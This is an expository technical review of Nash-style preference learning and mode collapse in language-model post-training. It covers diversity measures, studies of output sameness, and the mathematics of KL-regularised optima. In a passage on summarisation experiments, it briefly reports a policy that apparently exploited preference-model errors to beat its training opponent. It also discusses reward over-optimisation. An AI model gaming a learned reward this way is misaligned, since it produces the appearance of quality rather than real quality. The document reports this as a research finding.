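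This result is about small panels choosing among very many responses. In the Luce model, the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers one response to another is the first response's share of the two responses' combined weight, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. For a given set of responses, the one with the most weight will therefore nearly always beat every other by majority vote if the panel is large enough. A preference model trained on many people estimates the preferences of that larger population. A good answer may also have no strict Condorcet winner among its many paraphrases, but an equilibrium that mixes paraphrases preserves variety in wording rather than opinion.

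### Reward and win rate can disagree under Bradley–Terry

Without restrictions on the policy, the response with the highest Bradley–Terry reward also has the best win rate against any opponent. Munos and colleagues show that under a restriction, maximising reward and maximising win rate can require different policies. In their example, three responses have rewards of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must produce response 1 exactly twice as often as response 2.

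The policy with the highest expected reward gives response 1 two thirds of the time and response 2 one third. Its expected reward is (log 9)/3, or 0.73, compared with log 2, or 0.69, for always giving response 3. But response 3 beats response 1 two thirds of the time and response 2 with probability 2/11, so against the mixture it wins

(2/3) · (2/3) + (1/3) · (2/11) = 50/99, or 50.5%.

A response with a very high reward can raise the average reward without limit, but its win rate cannot exceed 100%. The margin in this example is tiny and the restriction is artificial, though a strong KL penalty towards a reference policy with the same two-to-one ratio would have a similar effect. The example shows that choosing between the two objectives is a choice about goals, even when the reward model is perfect.

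### Data for every possible opponent

The Nash objective needs more complete comparison data than reward maximisation does. Suppose the win rate between A and C in the A/B/C example is unknown. If A wins 60% of the time, the equilibrium is A. If C wins 60% of the time, the three answers form a cycle and the equilibrium is 69% A, 15% B and 15% C. Good data on A's other comparisons cannot determine which case holds.

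Under Bradley–Terry, a cautious learner only needs comparisons that cover the policy it hopes to match. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proves that such coverage is not enough for general preferences. The proof constructs preference tables for which the data cover an equilibrium policy well, with a probability ratio of at most 2.6, but no learner is guaranteed to find a good policy. This holds even when the learner has a short list of candidate preference models that includes the true one.

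The usual sufficient condition, which comes from game theory, is unilateral coverage, meaning that the data must cover the equilibrium policy paired with every possible opponent. *REBEL* (2024) notes that for preferences this requires μ to cover every response any policy might produce, and conjectures that dropping the reward assumption makes this requirement unavoidable. DPO needs the same global coverage, which is impractical for long texts. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) observes that unilateral coverage is also hard to check, because it refers to an equilibrium that the developer has yet to find.

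Collecting fresh comparisons during training helps only if the policy explores. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, show that standard iterative Nash learning can have a loss that grows exponentially with 1/τ, so halving τ can square it. Policy updates alone may not produce the responses that would be informative to compare. Their algorithm explores deliberately, which in theory removes the exponential term.

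### From summaries to chat models

In the summarisation experiment mentioned earlier, Munos and colleagues also varied how much of the reference policy was mixed into the opponent. The table shows how often the judge, PaLM 2 Large, preferred summaries from each version to those from ordinary RLHF, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

| Weight of the reference policy in the opponent | Win rate against RLHF |
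|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (always the initial model) | 14.8% |

The last version, which was trained to beat the initial model, did so 94% of the time but lost badly to everything else. The researchers suspect that it exploited errors the preference model made when comparing it with that opponent. They caution against treating the table as a comparison of Nash learning and RLHF, because the two used different learned models and different KL weights. The policies were also small by current standards.

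Later work has moved to chat models, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the idea to diffusion models, which generate images. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of the mathematics, notes that finding an equilibrium needs more careful algorithm design than maximising reward, including conservative updates if the last policy is to converge. Preference models also take more computation to use. Scoring eight candidates takes eight evaluations of a reward model, while comparing every pair takes 28 evaluations of a preference model.

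Practical methods save money by giving up part of the theory. In the practical form of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO; Rosset et al., 2024), for example, the current policy writes several responses to each prompt, a stronger "teacher" model adds one, and a language model scores them all against a rubric. The policy then trains with the DPO loss on pairs whose scores differ widely, using the latest policy as the reference.

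*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) re-implemented this version on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using GPT-4o as both teacher and scorer. Over three rounds, Llama's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 13.6 percentage points to 45.3%, while Mistral's started at only 6.8% and reached 18.4%. When open-weight models replaced GPT-4o as annotator, the runs kept 62% and 82% of these gains.

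It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the Nash objective. Giving each response a single score makes it impossible to represent cyclic preferences, which preference models were meant to allow. In ablations, removing the teacher's responses, dropping pairs from earlier rounds, or accepting only pairs that the teacher's response won each lowered the result by 6 to 10 points. Raising the number of the policy's own samples from one to seven per prompt changed the result by at most 2.1 points, though more samples should give a better estimate of a response's win rate against the current policy. Learning from a stronger model's text may therefore explain much of the gain, as it did in Pan and colleagues' DPO experiments, but Tsai and colleagues did not run a comparable test of plain imitation.

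GPT-4o was also the judge, and the paper cites evidence that judges favour models trained on the judge's own output. Every result comes from a single run. The convergence guarantee applies to an average over all rounds of exact updates, not to the one checkpoint a developer would release.

Iterative Nash Policy Optimization stays closer to the original idea because it uses a true pairwise preference model and no proprietary teacher. Tsai and colleagues quote an AlpacaEval 2 score of 42.6% for it, starting from a Llama 3 8B model after supervised fine-tuning. They also quote 44.7% for SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO that assumes a reward, starting from the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The different starting points prevent a fair comparison, but these scores provide no evidence that dropping the reward assumption improves performance on standard benchmarks.

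## What mode collapse is and where it has been observed

Mode collapse is the loss of acceptable modes as a policy's probability concentrates on a few of them. A mode is a group of similar responses that carries a substantial share of the probability. A policy can favour a good response and still lose others that people would have liked just as much. For example, a model asked for a metaphor about time might at first compare it to a river, a thief, a weaver or a candle, but after training write about rivers almost every time.

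Losing modes counts as mode collapse only if those modes were acceptable, so a policy that just stops writing gibberish has not collapsed. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), a paper on keeping responses varied during reinforcement learning, similarly defines mode collapse as concentration on a few high-reward responses at the expense of equally valid ones.

The definition also needs a standard of comparison, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) uses a target distribution. A model has collapsed if its outputs are on average more similar to one another than the target's, and it is over-dispersed if they are less similar. The target might be the same model at an earlier stage of training, or a collection of human writing. For example, a model that chooses the river 80% of the time matches people if they also choose it 80% of the time, but has collapsed if they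 choose it 30% of the time.

### What mode collapse is not

Token entropy, the uncertainty in the model's choice of each next token, can fall without mode collapse and rise despite it. Token entropies add up over a response to give the entropy of the whole response, which depends on wording as well as ideas. Suppose a policy writes a river metaphor or a thief metaphor with equal probability, each in eight equally likely wordings. Its entropy is log 16, or 2.77. If training leaves one wording of each, entropy falls to log 2, or 0.69, but the policy still uses both ideas. If training removes the thief metaphor and the policy now writes the river metaphor in 32 equally likely wordings, entropy rises to log 32, or 3.47, even though the policy has lost an idea.

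*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found that wording became more varied while content became more similar in the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models. On short-story prompts, a score for distinct phrases rose from 0.23 in the base model, before any fine-tuning, to 0.80 in one of the finished models. Over the same training, the average distance in meaning between two stories for the same prompt fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

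A model's responses can also stop depending on the prompt while the entropy for each prompt stays steady. Wang, Gui and colleagues call this template collapse in *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of language models trained by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks. Suppose there are two equally common tasks and four ways of reasoning. At first the model uses the first two ways equally often on one task and the last two on the other. Later it uses the first two equally often on both. Within each task, entropy is log 2 throughout. But the mutual information between task and reasoning, which measures how much one reveals about the other, falls from log 2 to zero. In the *RAGEN-2* experiments, mutual information fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high.

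Reward over-optimisation, in which the learned reward rises while true quality falls, concerns how good the responses are, not how varied they are, so either it or mode collapse can happen without the other. In the earlier length example, a policy could write about a thousand subjects and still make every response too long. Conversely, a language-model judge preferred the finished Olmo 3 models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, even though the effective number of different stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

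The two can also occur together. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues) describes image models that gain reward by settling on a single style or by overexposing every picture. A single style may only make the pictures alike, but overexposure makes them worse.

Training on generated text can also narrow a model, which researchers usually call model collapse. Rare responses disappear by chance, without any reward or preference for the ones that remain. If a model gives some answer 1% of the time and its successor learns from 100 of its samples, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the answer. A successor that only reproduces its training data will then never give it. Over several generations, the rarest responses tend to disappear first. Preference training, by contrast, can remove a common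 response in a single round, even if people wrote all the text.

Some questions have one right answer, and a policy should concentrate on it. Suppose a model attempts an arithmetic problem 16 times, getting it right nine times and giving a different wrong answer each of the other seven times. If training makes all 16 attempts correct, the number of distinct answers falls from eight to one, but the model loses no acceptable answer.

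Karouzos and colleagues measured the distance in meaning among all 16 outputs and among only the correct ones, to separate the removal of errors from narrowing among good answers. On instructions with checkable format requirements, 83% of the fall in diversity remained when they looked only at correct outputs. The figure was 57–64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of programming problems and under 10% for another, HumanEval. The HumanEval figure may understate the narrowing, because the correct solutions had also become more alike in program structure.

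### What each measure misses

In a hypothetical example, three policies write metaphors about time, and an automatic similarity measure scores a pair of responses 0.9 if they share an idea and 0.7 if they do not. The third policy's other ideas are a thief, a weaver and a candle.

| | Four ideas equally often, two wordings each | One idea, eight wordings | River 85%, three other ideas 5% each, two wordings each |
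|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the texts | 2.08 | 2.08 | 1.28 |
| Effective number of ideas | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Ideas expected in 50 samples | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Average similarity | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Entropy is the same for the first two policies, although one has four times as many ideas.

Distinct n-grams, the share of short word sequences in a set of responses that are not repeats, have a similar weakness. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" share two of their three two-word sequences but express different ideas. "Time is a river that carries us along" expresses the same idea as "The hours flow like a stream, bearing everyone onward", yet they have no two-word sequences in common. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) reports results for several measures on a benchmark where people wrote either five different continuations of a text or five paraphrases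 of one continuation. On one part of the benchmark, distinct n-grams separated the two kinds of set about 51% of the time, no better than chance. A measure based on sentence embeddings, which are vectors meant to represent a text's meaning, separated them 76–85% of the time.

Embedding distance therefore follows meaning better, but its scale is easy to misread. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that responses to the same prompt with different ideas have a median cosine similarity of 0.70–0.72, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Unrelated responses to different prompts score about 0.11. With the numbers assumed in the table, a policy with two equally common ideas would average 0.8, which looks close to complete repetition if 0.11 is the baseline.

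Embeddings also reflect style. In a pilot for *The One-Word Census* (2026), Parikh found that ernie-4.5 looked like the most unusual model by embedding distance because its answers were long and unusually formatted. When he limited every model to one word, ernie-4.5 was in the more conventional half.

Diversity can also be measured by counting clusters of similar responses, but the count depends on the algorithm. When Schaeffer and colleagues clustered 2,150 time metaphors from 43 models, one method found 42 or 44 clusters, depending on its settings, another found five and a third suggested four. The count also doesn't reflect how common each cluster is. In the table, the first and third policies both produce nearly four ideas in 50 samples, but a single idea makes up 85% of the third policy's output.

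The effective number of ideas accounts for how common each idea is. It is the exponential of the entropy over ideas, so four equally common ideas count as four. But an effective number of 1.8 could come from two ideas with fairly similar shares or from one dominant idea and several rare ones. Also reporting the share of the most common idea distinguishes these cases.

For problems with checkable answers, researchers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose two models both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first has an even chance on every problem, so with 16 independent attempts per problem its pass@16 is nearly 100%. The second always solves the same half of the problems and always fails the rest, so its pass@16 is still 50%. Pass@k does not show whether a model always uses the same correct method when several exist.

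Variety among correct answers can be useful even when one correct answer is enough. Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems, though one model's correct outputs were half as diverse as the other's. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy by 15 points for the more diverse model and 7 points for the less diverse one.

Measuring the diversity of one model's output on one prompt also doesn't detect similarity across prompts, as in template collapse, or across models. Suppose 25 models each divide their answers evenly among the same four ideas. Each model looks varied, but once someone has seen all four ideas from one model, the others add nothing new. If each model instead always gives a single answer that no other model gives, the group offers 25 ideas even though every model in it has collapsed.

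Scoring the quality of individual responses does not reveal mode collapse, because a repeated answer can score well every time. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a case in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5.

### The text-davinci dispute

The belief that RLHF causes mode collapse in language models comes in large part from a mistake about how one model was trained. In 2022, a researcher who writes as Janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 put far more of its probability on a few continuations than the older davinci did. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, for example, it strongly favoured 97. Janus linked this behaviour to RLHF because OpenAI had said little about how it trained the model. OpenAI had actually used supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples.

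Members of the AI safety company Conjecture then tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. In *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, they report that the preference for 97 did not recur. They measured the entropy of the models' random numbers on four prompts and found that the base model, davinci, did not consistently have the highest. On another prompt, davinci had the lowest entropy of the three models.

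This evidence was narrow, as the post acknowledges. The prompts all asked for random numbers. Commenters also pointed out that davinci was not the base model for either of its successors, and the post was later updated to include a comparison with the correct base model. The post also cites OpenAI's GPT-4 report, published after the experiments, which shows that RLHF made the model's probabilities less accurate and more concentrated.

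One commenter objected that text-davinci-003 wrote much narrower poetry than its predecessor and that entropy might not show this. He recalled an earlier model, described by the researcher Paul Christiano, that ended every story with a wedding party, even though each word before the wedding could be as hard to predict as ever. He suggested using embeddings, but one of the post's authors had already tried them and given up because similar completions had embeddings that were far apart.

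The exchange showed that a model can collapse on some prompts without RLHF, so comparing a finished model with its base model can't identify the cause. It left open whether RLHF causes more collapse than supervised fine-tuning does.

### Sameness within and across models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known survey of finished models. It tested more than 70 models and gives details for 25, each of which gave 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests taken from real chatbot conversations. For 79% of the model-request pairs, the average similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8.

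Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. In the most extreme cases, their answers were identical. Two versions of Qwen, asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Jiang and colleagues also pooled the answers from all 25 models and found that the 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight different models on average.

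Jiang and colleagues present the low similarity of randomly paired responses only as a guide to the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues made a stricter comparison, using pairs of responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas. They identified these pairs by clustering in one version and by a language model's labels in the other, and found that 20–32% of them have a similarity above 0.8. The figure is 61% for the pairs of ordinary responses that Jiang and colleagues collected with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Much of the reported similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in a similar style, but some remains unexplained.

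Schaeffer and colleagues also examined Jiang and colleagues' main example, the request for a metaphor about time. A two-dimensional plot of the responses shows two prominent regions, which Jiang and colleagues label as the river and the weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the 2,150 responses from 43 of the original models. The river appears in 90.2% of them, weaving appears in only 3.3%, and many other comparisons appear rarely, so the models concentrate heavily on one idea instead of two.

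Whether this counts as collapse depends on the target distribution. The river is an old metaphor for time, and neither study measured how often people choose it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses but suspected that language models had written most of them. Time also produced some of the least varied responses among the 12 topics they tested with newer models.

Parikh avoids both embeddings and the missing human baseline by asking for single words. He gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", eight times each, and counted exact matches. When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. When asked to pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. For 28 of the 96 requests, one answer made up at least 80% of the responses.

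The one-word limit doesn't seem to explain this, since oak was just as dominant when models could answer freely. Word frequency in ordinary text doesn't seem to explain it either. If models had chosen among the observed answers in proportion to how common the words are, the leading answer would have averaged 12% of answers, but it averaged 63%. Psychologists have recorded what people name for 20 of the same categories, and the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of them.

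This is good evidence that models as a group show less variety than people in small choices. But single words do not show how much variety remains in longer responses, and a survey of finished models cannot show which training stage removed it.

### Which stage of training removes the variety

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) compared models after supervised fine-tuning with models after RLHF. The RLHF models handled unfamiliar inputs better but produced less varied outputs. According to a summary by Karouzos and colleagues, variety fell both among responses to the same input and across responses to different inputs. Because the comparison starts after supervised fine-tuning, it does not show how much variety that stage had already removed.

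Two studies from 2026 begin with the base model and use openly published models whose developers also released the intermediate versions. After supervised fine-tuning, these models were trained with DPO on preference data and then with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program checks the answer. The last stage involves no human preferences, so DPO is the preference training in these comparisons.

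Khoriaty and colleagues had OLMo 2 7B generate ten responses to each prompt in two sets, one of everyday instructions and one that invites novel answers. To score the ten responses to a prompt, they measured how hard the last one was for a separate base model to predict after the others. They multiplied this by a measure of how plausible the responses were, so that random text would not count as diverse.

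Karouzos and colleagues tested two versions of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, stories and questions about contested values, with 16 responses to each prompt. Supervised fine-tuning for the "Think" version used about 2.3 million examples of reasoning, all written by two other models. The "Instruct" version used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. The figures for Olmo 3 are average embedding distances.

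| Percentage of the base model's diversity left | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, everyday instructions (Khoriaty and colleagues) | 68 | 59 | 58 |
| OLMo 2, prompts for novelty (Khoriaty and colleagues) | 77 | 65 | 63 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (Karouzos and colleagues) | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| Olmo 3 Think (Karouzos and colleagues) | 38 | 34 | 38 |

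Supervised fine-tuning accounts for the largest part of the loss in every row. It contributes 76% and 63% of the total for the two sets of OLMo 2 prompts, 58% for Olmo 3 Instruct and practically all for Olmo 3 Think. DPO contributes 22%, 32%, 35% and 6% respectively.

These shares may understate the effect of preference training, because it follows supervised fine-tuning and can only remove the diversity that is left. DPO cut the remaining diversity in Olmo 3 Instruct by 37%, about the same proportion as supervised fine-tuning had removed from the base model. In the other three rows, it cut the remaining diversity by 11–15%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO had little effect on the Think version because that version was already so narrow.

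Developers started Instruct's supervised fine-tuning from the Think version rather than the base model. Think had already been through its own supervised fine-tuning, and only 38% of the diversity was left. Training on the broader data raised that to 62%. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore restore diversity as well as remove it, depending on the data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reaches the same conclusion from other experiments, in which further fine-tuning moved a model's diversity towards the target whether it started too high or too low.

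Both studies' percentages are approximate because of how they measured diversity. Khoriaty and colleagues' score can be higher for incoherent responses. In a test with artificial responses, an incoherent set scored 0.29 with the same scoring model, while a coherent set with several ideas scored 0.19. Part of the drop after supervised fine-tuning may therefore reflect more coherent text, although more conventional measures also fell. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6. The recommended setting for the base model is 1.0, so its responses were probably less varied than usual.

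The average losses across the 15 tasks partly reflect gains in accuracy, but diversity also fell on problems without one right answer. On PRISM, which includes contested questions about values, the Think version lost 78% of the base model's diversity. When Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the reasoning it produces before answering, its answers remained about as similar, so the narrowing does not depend on that reasoning.

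Parikh also applied his one-word test to three openly published training pipelines and found that the largest shift towards the answers other models give came during supervised fine-tuning, with little change afterwards. He notes that a study by Liu, using a different measure, instead traced the loss of variety within a model to preference optimisation. The two measures can differ because a model can start naming the same tree as other models during supervised fine-tuning and still lose variety in its essays later.

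Longer supervised fine-tuning can also reduce a model's variety. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen programming model on the same 5,000 problems for between one and about six passes. More passes raised its success on a single attempt but lowered its entropy. After subsequent reinforcement learning, the best pass@10 was 81% for the version with the fewest passes and 48% for the one with the most. A larger DeepSeek model kept more entropy and did not show this reversal. The test used only 40 problems, but it suggests that choosing the version with the highest single-attempt success may leave little variety for reinforcement learning to improve on.

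Reinforcement learning does not always reduce a model's diversity much. Karouzos and colleagues also studied six versions of Olmo 3 trained directly from the base model by reinforcement learning on automatically calculated rewards. These versions kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but solved only 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

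In both Olmo studies, preference training means DPO on a fixed set of pairs, and the reinforcement learning stage of Think and Instruct relies on automatic checks. Neither study follows a policy through long optimisation against a reward model fitted to human comparisons, so their results show how common training recipes affect variety, but not how much more of it a policy would lose if the developer kept optimising.

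## Why the optimum itself is concentrated

Some loss of variety would occur even if training worked perfectly, because the policy that best satisfies the objective can itself be narrow. Take a prompt with two responses. Raters prefer the first 60% of the time, and the reference policy produces each half the time. Any single pair fits the Bradley–Terry model, so with unlimited judgements the reward model reproduces the 60% exactly, with a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. The optimum multiplies the odds between two responses by e raised to the gap divided by τ, which here gives

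π(first) / π(second) = (0.6/0.4)^(1/τ).

At τ = 1 the policy produces the first response 60% of the time, as often as raters prefer it. At τ = 0.1 the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, so the policy produces the first response 98.3% of the time. The table shows how often the policy produces the preferred response for other preference rates and KL weights.

| Raters who prefer the favourite | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 |
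|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The general result comes from Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. If a share p(y) of judgements favours y over the only alternative, the optimum is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p(y)^(1/τ).

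The proposition assumes that there are two responses, that the reward model minimises the Bradley–Terry loss on the whole population's preferences, and that the policy solves the penalised objective exactly. It also applies to DPO, which has the same optimum. Slocum and colleagues put the usual values of τ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the preference shares to a power between 10 and 100. Rafailov and colleagues used a τ of 0.5 for summaries, which gives a power of only 2.

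The policy matches the raters at τ = 1 only because the reference policy produces the responses equally often. If the reference policy produces the favourite 10% of the time, the optimal policy produces it 14% of the time at τ = 1 and 87% at τ = 0.1.

Slocum and colleagues extend the formula to many responses by assuming that people's rankings follow the Luce model described earlier. p(y) is then the share of people who rank y first. In one of their examples, a survey question about the best way to reduce income inequality, 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage and the other three options get 20%, 15% and 10%. With τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each option equal probability, the formula gives the minimum wage a probability of more than 99.99%.

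The assumption about rankings matters. In the A/B/C example, 60% of raters rank A first, 35% B and 5% C, so the extended formula would give A 99.5%. The policy trained under an even μ is also concentrated, but on B, which it gives 90%.

### Expected reward and the penalty

Expected reward is a weighted average, so moving probability from a lower-scoring response to a higher-scoring one always raises it. Without a penalty, the best policy therefore produces only top-scoring responses. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) proves this for image generators and adds that if several images tie for the top score, every mixture of them is equally good.

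The KL penalty limits how much the policy concentrates probability on high-reward responses, but this limit is weak when τ is small. In the first example, moving from a 60–40 split to 98.3–1.7 raises the expected reward by 0.155 and the KL divergence by 0.587. The penalty therefore grows by 0.059 at τ = 0.1, which is less than the gain in reward, but by 0.587 at τ = 1, which is more.

Researchers disagree about which term to blame. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to expected reward, and argues that the penalty only pushes the other way and needs careful tuning. The second account is right about the direction of each force, since dropping the penalty from the example would give the favourite 100%. Slocum and colleagues' complaint is really that one number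 does two jobs. The penalty splits into two parts:

− τ · KL(π‖π_ref) = τ · H(π) + τ · Σ π(y) · log π_ref(y).

The first part rewards variety, and the second rewards responses that are likely under the reference policy. A developer who lowers τ to let the policy move further from the reference policy also lowers the reward for variety. Some later methods give the two parts separate weights.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) make the most general version of the argument in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Maximising the penalised objective means minimising the policy's KL divergence from the optimum, so a better optimiser only brings the policy closer to that optimum, however narrow it is.

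The optimal policy depends exponentially on reward, so small differences in reward become large ratios in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of a low KL weight. At that value, a reward difference of 0.01, which corresponds to raters preferring one response 50.25% of the time, multiplies the odds of that response over the other by about 22,000.

The optimum is also concentrated at ordinary settings, though less so. Suppose the reference policy compares time to a river in 40% of its responses, a thief in 30%, a weaver in 20% and a candle in 10%. If the river scores 0.2 higher than the others, raters prefer it to each of them 55% of the time. At τ = 0.1, the optimal policy uses the river in 83% of its responses, the thief in 8%, the weaver in 6% and the candle in 3%.

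Slocum and colleagues expect a trained policy to pick one of two synonyms nearly all the time, even when people have no strong preference. The table suggests that this depends on how weak the preference is. With a 51% preference, the split is 60–40 at τ = 0.1, and one word nearly vanishes only when τ falls to about 0.01.

### When rewards are equal

If two responses have the same reward, the optimum keeps their relative proportions from the reference policy. With equal rewards, the four metaphors would stay at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% for every τ.

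Exact ties are common in reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where a program gives a response 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Many different policies can then always give correct responses. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective without a penalty gives all of these policies the same value, so it doesn't favour a varied policy over one that repeats a single solution. Even a tiny penalty selects one of them. As τ approaches zero, the optimum converges to the reference policy restricted to its correct responses.

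For example, suppose the reference policy solves a problem by a common method 30% of the time and by a rare method 0.3% of the time, and otherwise fails. At τ = 0.1, the optimum almost never fails, and it uses the common method 99% of the time and the rare one 1%. The rare method is more than three times as frequent as before, but the ratio between the two is still 100 to 1, and no choice of τ changes it. *SAGE* (2026) objects to this because the rare solutions may contain different ways of reasoning that training then neglects.

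GX-Chen and colleagues count equal rewards among the common settings that lead to a narrow optimum. That is accurate if the reference policy already heavily favours one kind of correct response. But the optimum keeps every correct mode the reference policy had, so whether it counts as collapsed depends on what it is compared with. If the reference policy is a fine-tuned model, the optimum preserves its proportions, including any narrowing from the fine-tuning, and so may well have collapsed compared with the base model.

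### Reversing the KL divergence

The usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), is a reverse KL divergence, which averages over the policy's own responses, while the forward version, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference policy's responses.

Reverse and forward KL penalise missing responses very differently. Suppose a target distribution uses the river and the thief half the time each, and a policy always uses the river. The reverse KL, from the policy to the target, is log 2, or 0.69. The forward KL is infinite, because the target produces a response that the policy never does. This is why researchers often describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking" and forward KL as "mass-covering", and suggest forward KL as a cure for mode collapse.

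This intuition concerns policies that cannot match the target, or have not yet done so. If a policy can match the target, both divergences reach zero when it does. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) uses the forward KL divergence from a target that gives higher-reward responses more probability. That divergence is intractable over all possible responses, so the method approximates it within groups of sampled ones. This can stop a policy from missing modes that hold a substantial share of the target's probability. But if the target gives one response a probability of 98.3%, a policy that matches the target will too.

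Using forward KL as the penalty towards the reference policy changes the target. Setting the derivative of the new objective to zero gives

π(y) = τ · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Responses with equal rewards again keep the reference policy's proportions. When rewards differ, the ratio between two responses depends on how far each reward lies below λ and no longer on an exponential. In the 60–40 example with an even reference policy, the favourite's share is:

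| τ | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 89% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 98.8% |

This supports GX-Chen and colleagues' warning that a forward KL penalty need not cover every mode. Even under that penalty, the more popular response gets nearly all the probability as τ shrinks. But the direction of the penalty greatly affects how much is left for the less popular response. At τ = 0.01, its probability is 1.2% under the forward penalty and about 1 in 4 × 10¹⁷ under the reverse penalty.

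That difference may explain an experiment that seems to contradict them. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that training on checkable tasks with a reverse KL objective produced a single style of solution, while a forward KL objective produced several. The paper likens the forward penalty to making the model keep rehearsing examples drawn from the reference policy. Rehearsal can preserve a style the reference policy already uses, but it cannot add a new one or make a rare one common.

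### Positive but negligible probability

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which concerns models that score individual steps of reasoning, claims in a corollary that a KL penalty prevents the policy from collapsing onto one response or a few. The paper infers this from the fact that, if the reference policy gives every response some probability, the penalised objective has a unique optimum that does too.

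The first half of the corollary is correct, but the conclusion does not follow in any useful sense. With r_max for the highest reward, the penalty guarantees each response a probability of at least

π_ref(y) · exp(−(r_max − r(y))/τ).

This probability is always positive but can be arbitrarily small. In the 60–40 example at τ = 0.01, a system that produced a billion responses a second would take about 13 years, on average, to produce the less popular one. Even without a penalty, a language model gives every response a positive probability, because the function that turns its scores into token probabilities never outputs zero. This was true even of the models that answered "oak" 95% of the time. A mode needs a substantial probability, and whether it keeps one depends on how large τ is relative to the reward gap.

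A large enough τ protects the minority response. If the reference policy is even, keeping that response's probability at 10% or more requires a τ of at least 0.18 for a 60–40 preference and 0.63 for an 80–20 one. In an earlier version of their paper, GX-Chen and colleagues likewise concluded that mode coverage depends mainly on the penalty's strength and the scale of the rewards relative to the reference probabilities, and less on the direction of the divergence.

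τ protects bad alternatives as well as good ones. At τ = 1, a response that loses 95% of its comparisons with the favourite still appears once for every 19 times the favourite does. Developers choose a small τ partly to get rid of such responses, but a small τ also removes responses that lose only 60% of their comparisons with the favourite.

### Unanimous labels

So far the reward gaps have reflected what people prefer. Two features of comparison data can widen them.

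The fitted gap for a pair is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of recorded judgements that favour the winner. It grows slowly near 50% and very fast near 100%:

| Share of judgements for the winner | 60% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted reward gap | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 | 6.91 | infinite |

Raising a preference probability from 99% to about 99.3% adds as much reward as raising it from 50% to 60%. When judgements are unanimous, the reward gap is infinite, so no value of τ can keep the losing response in the policy.

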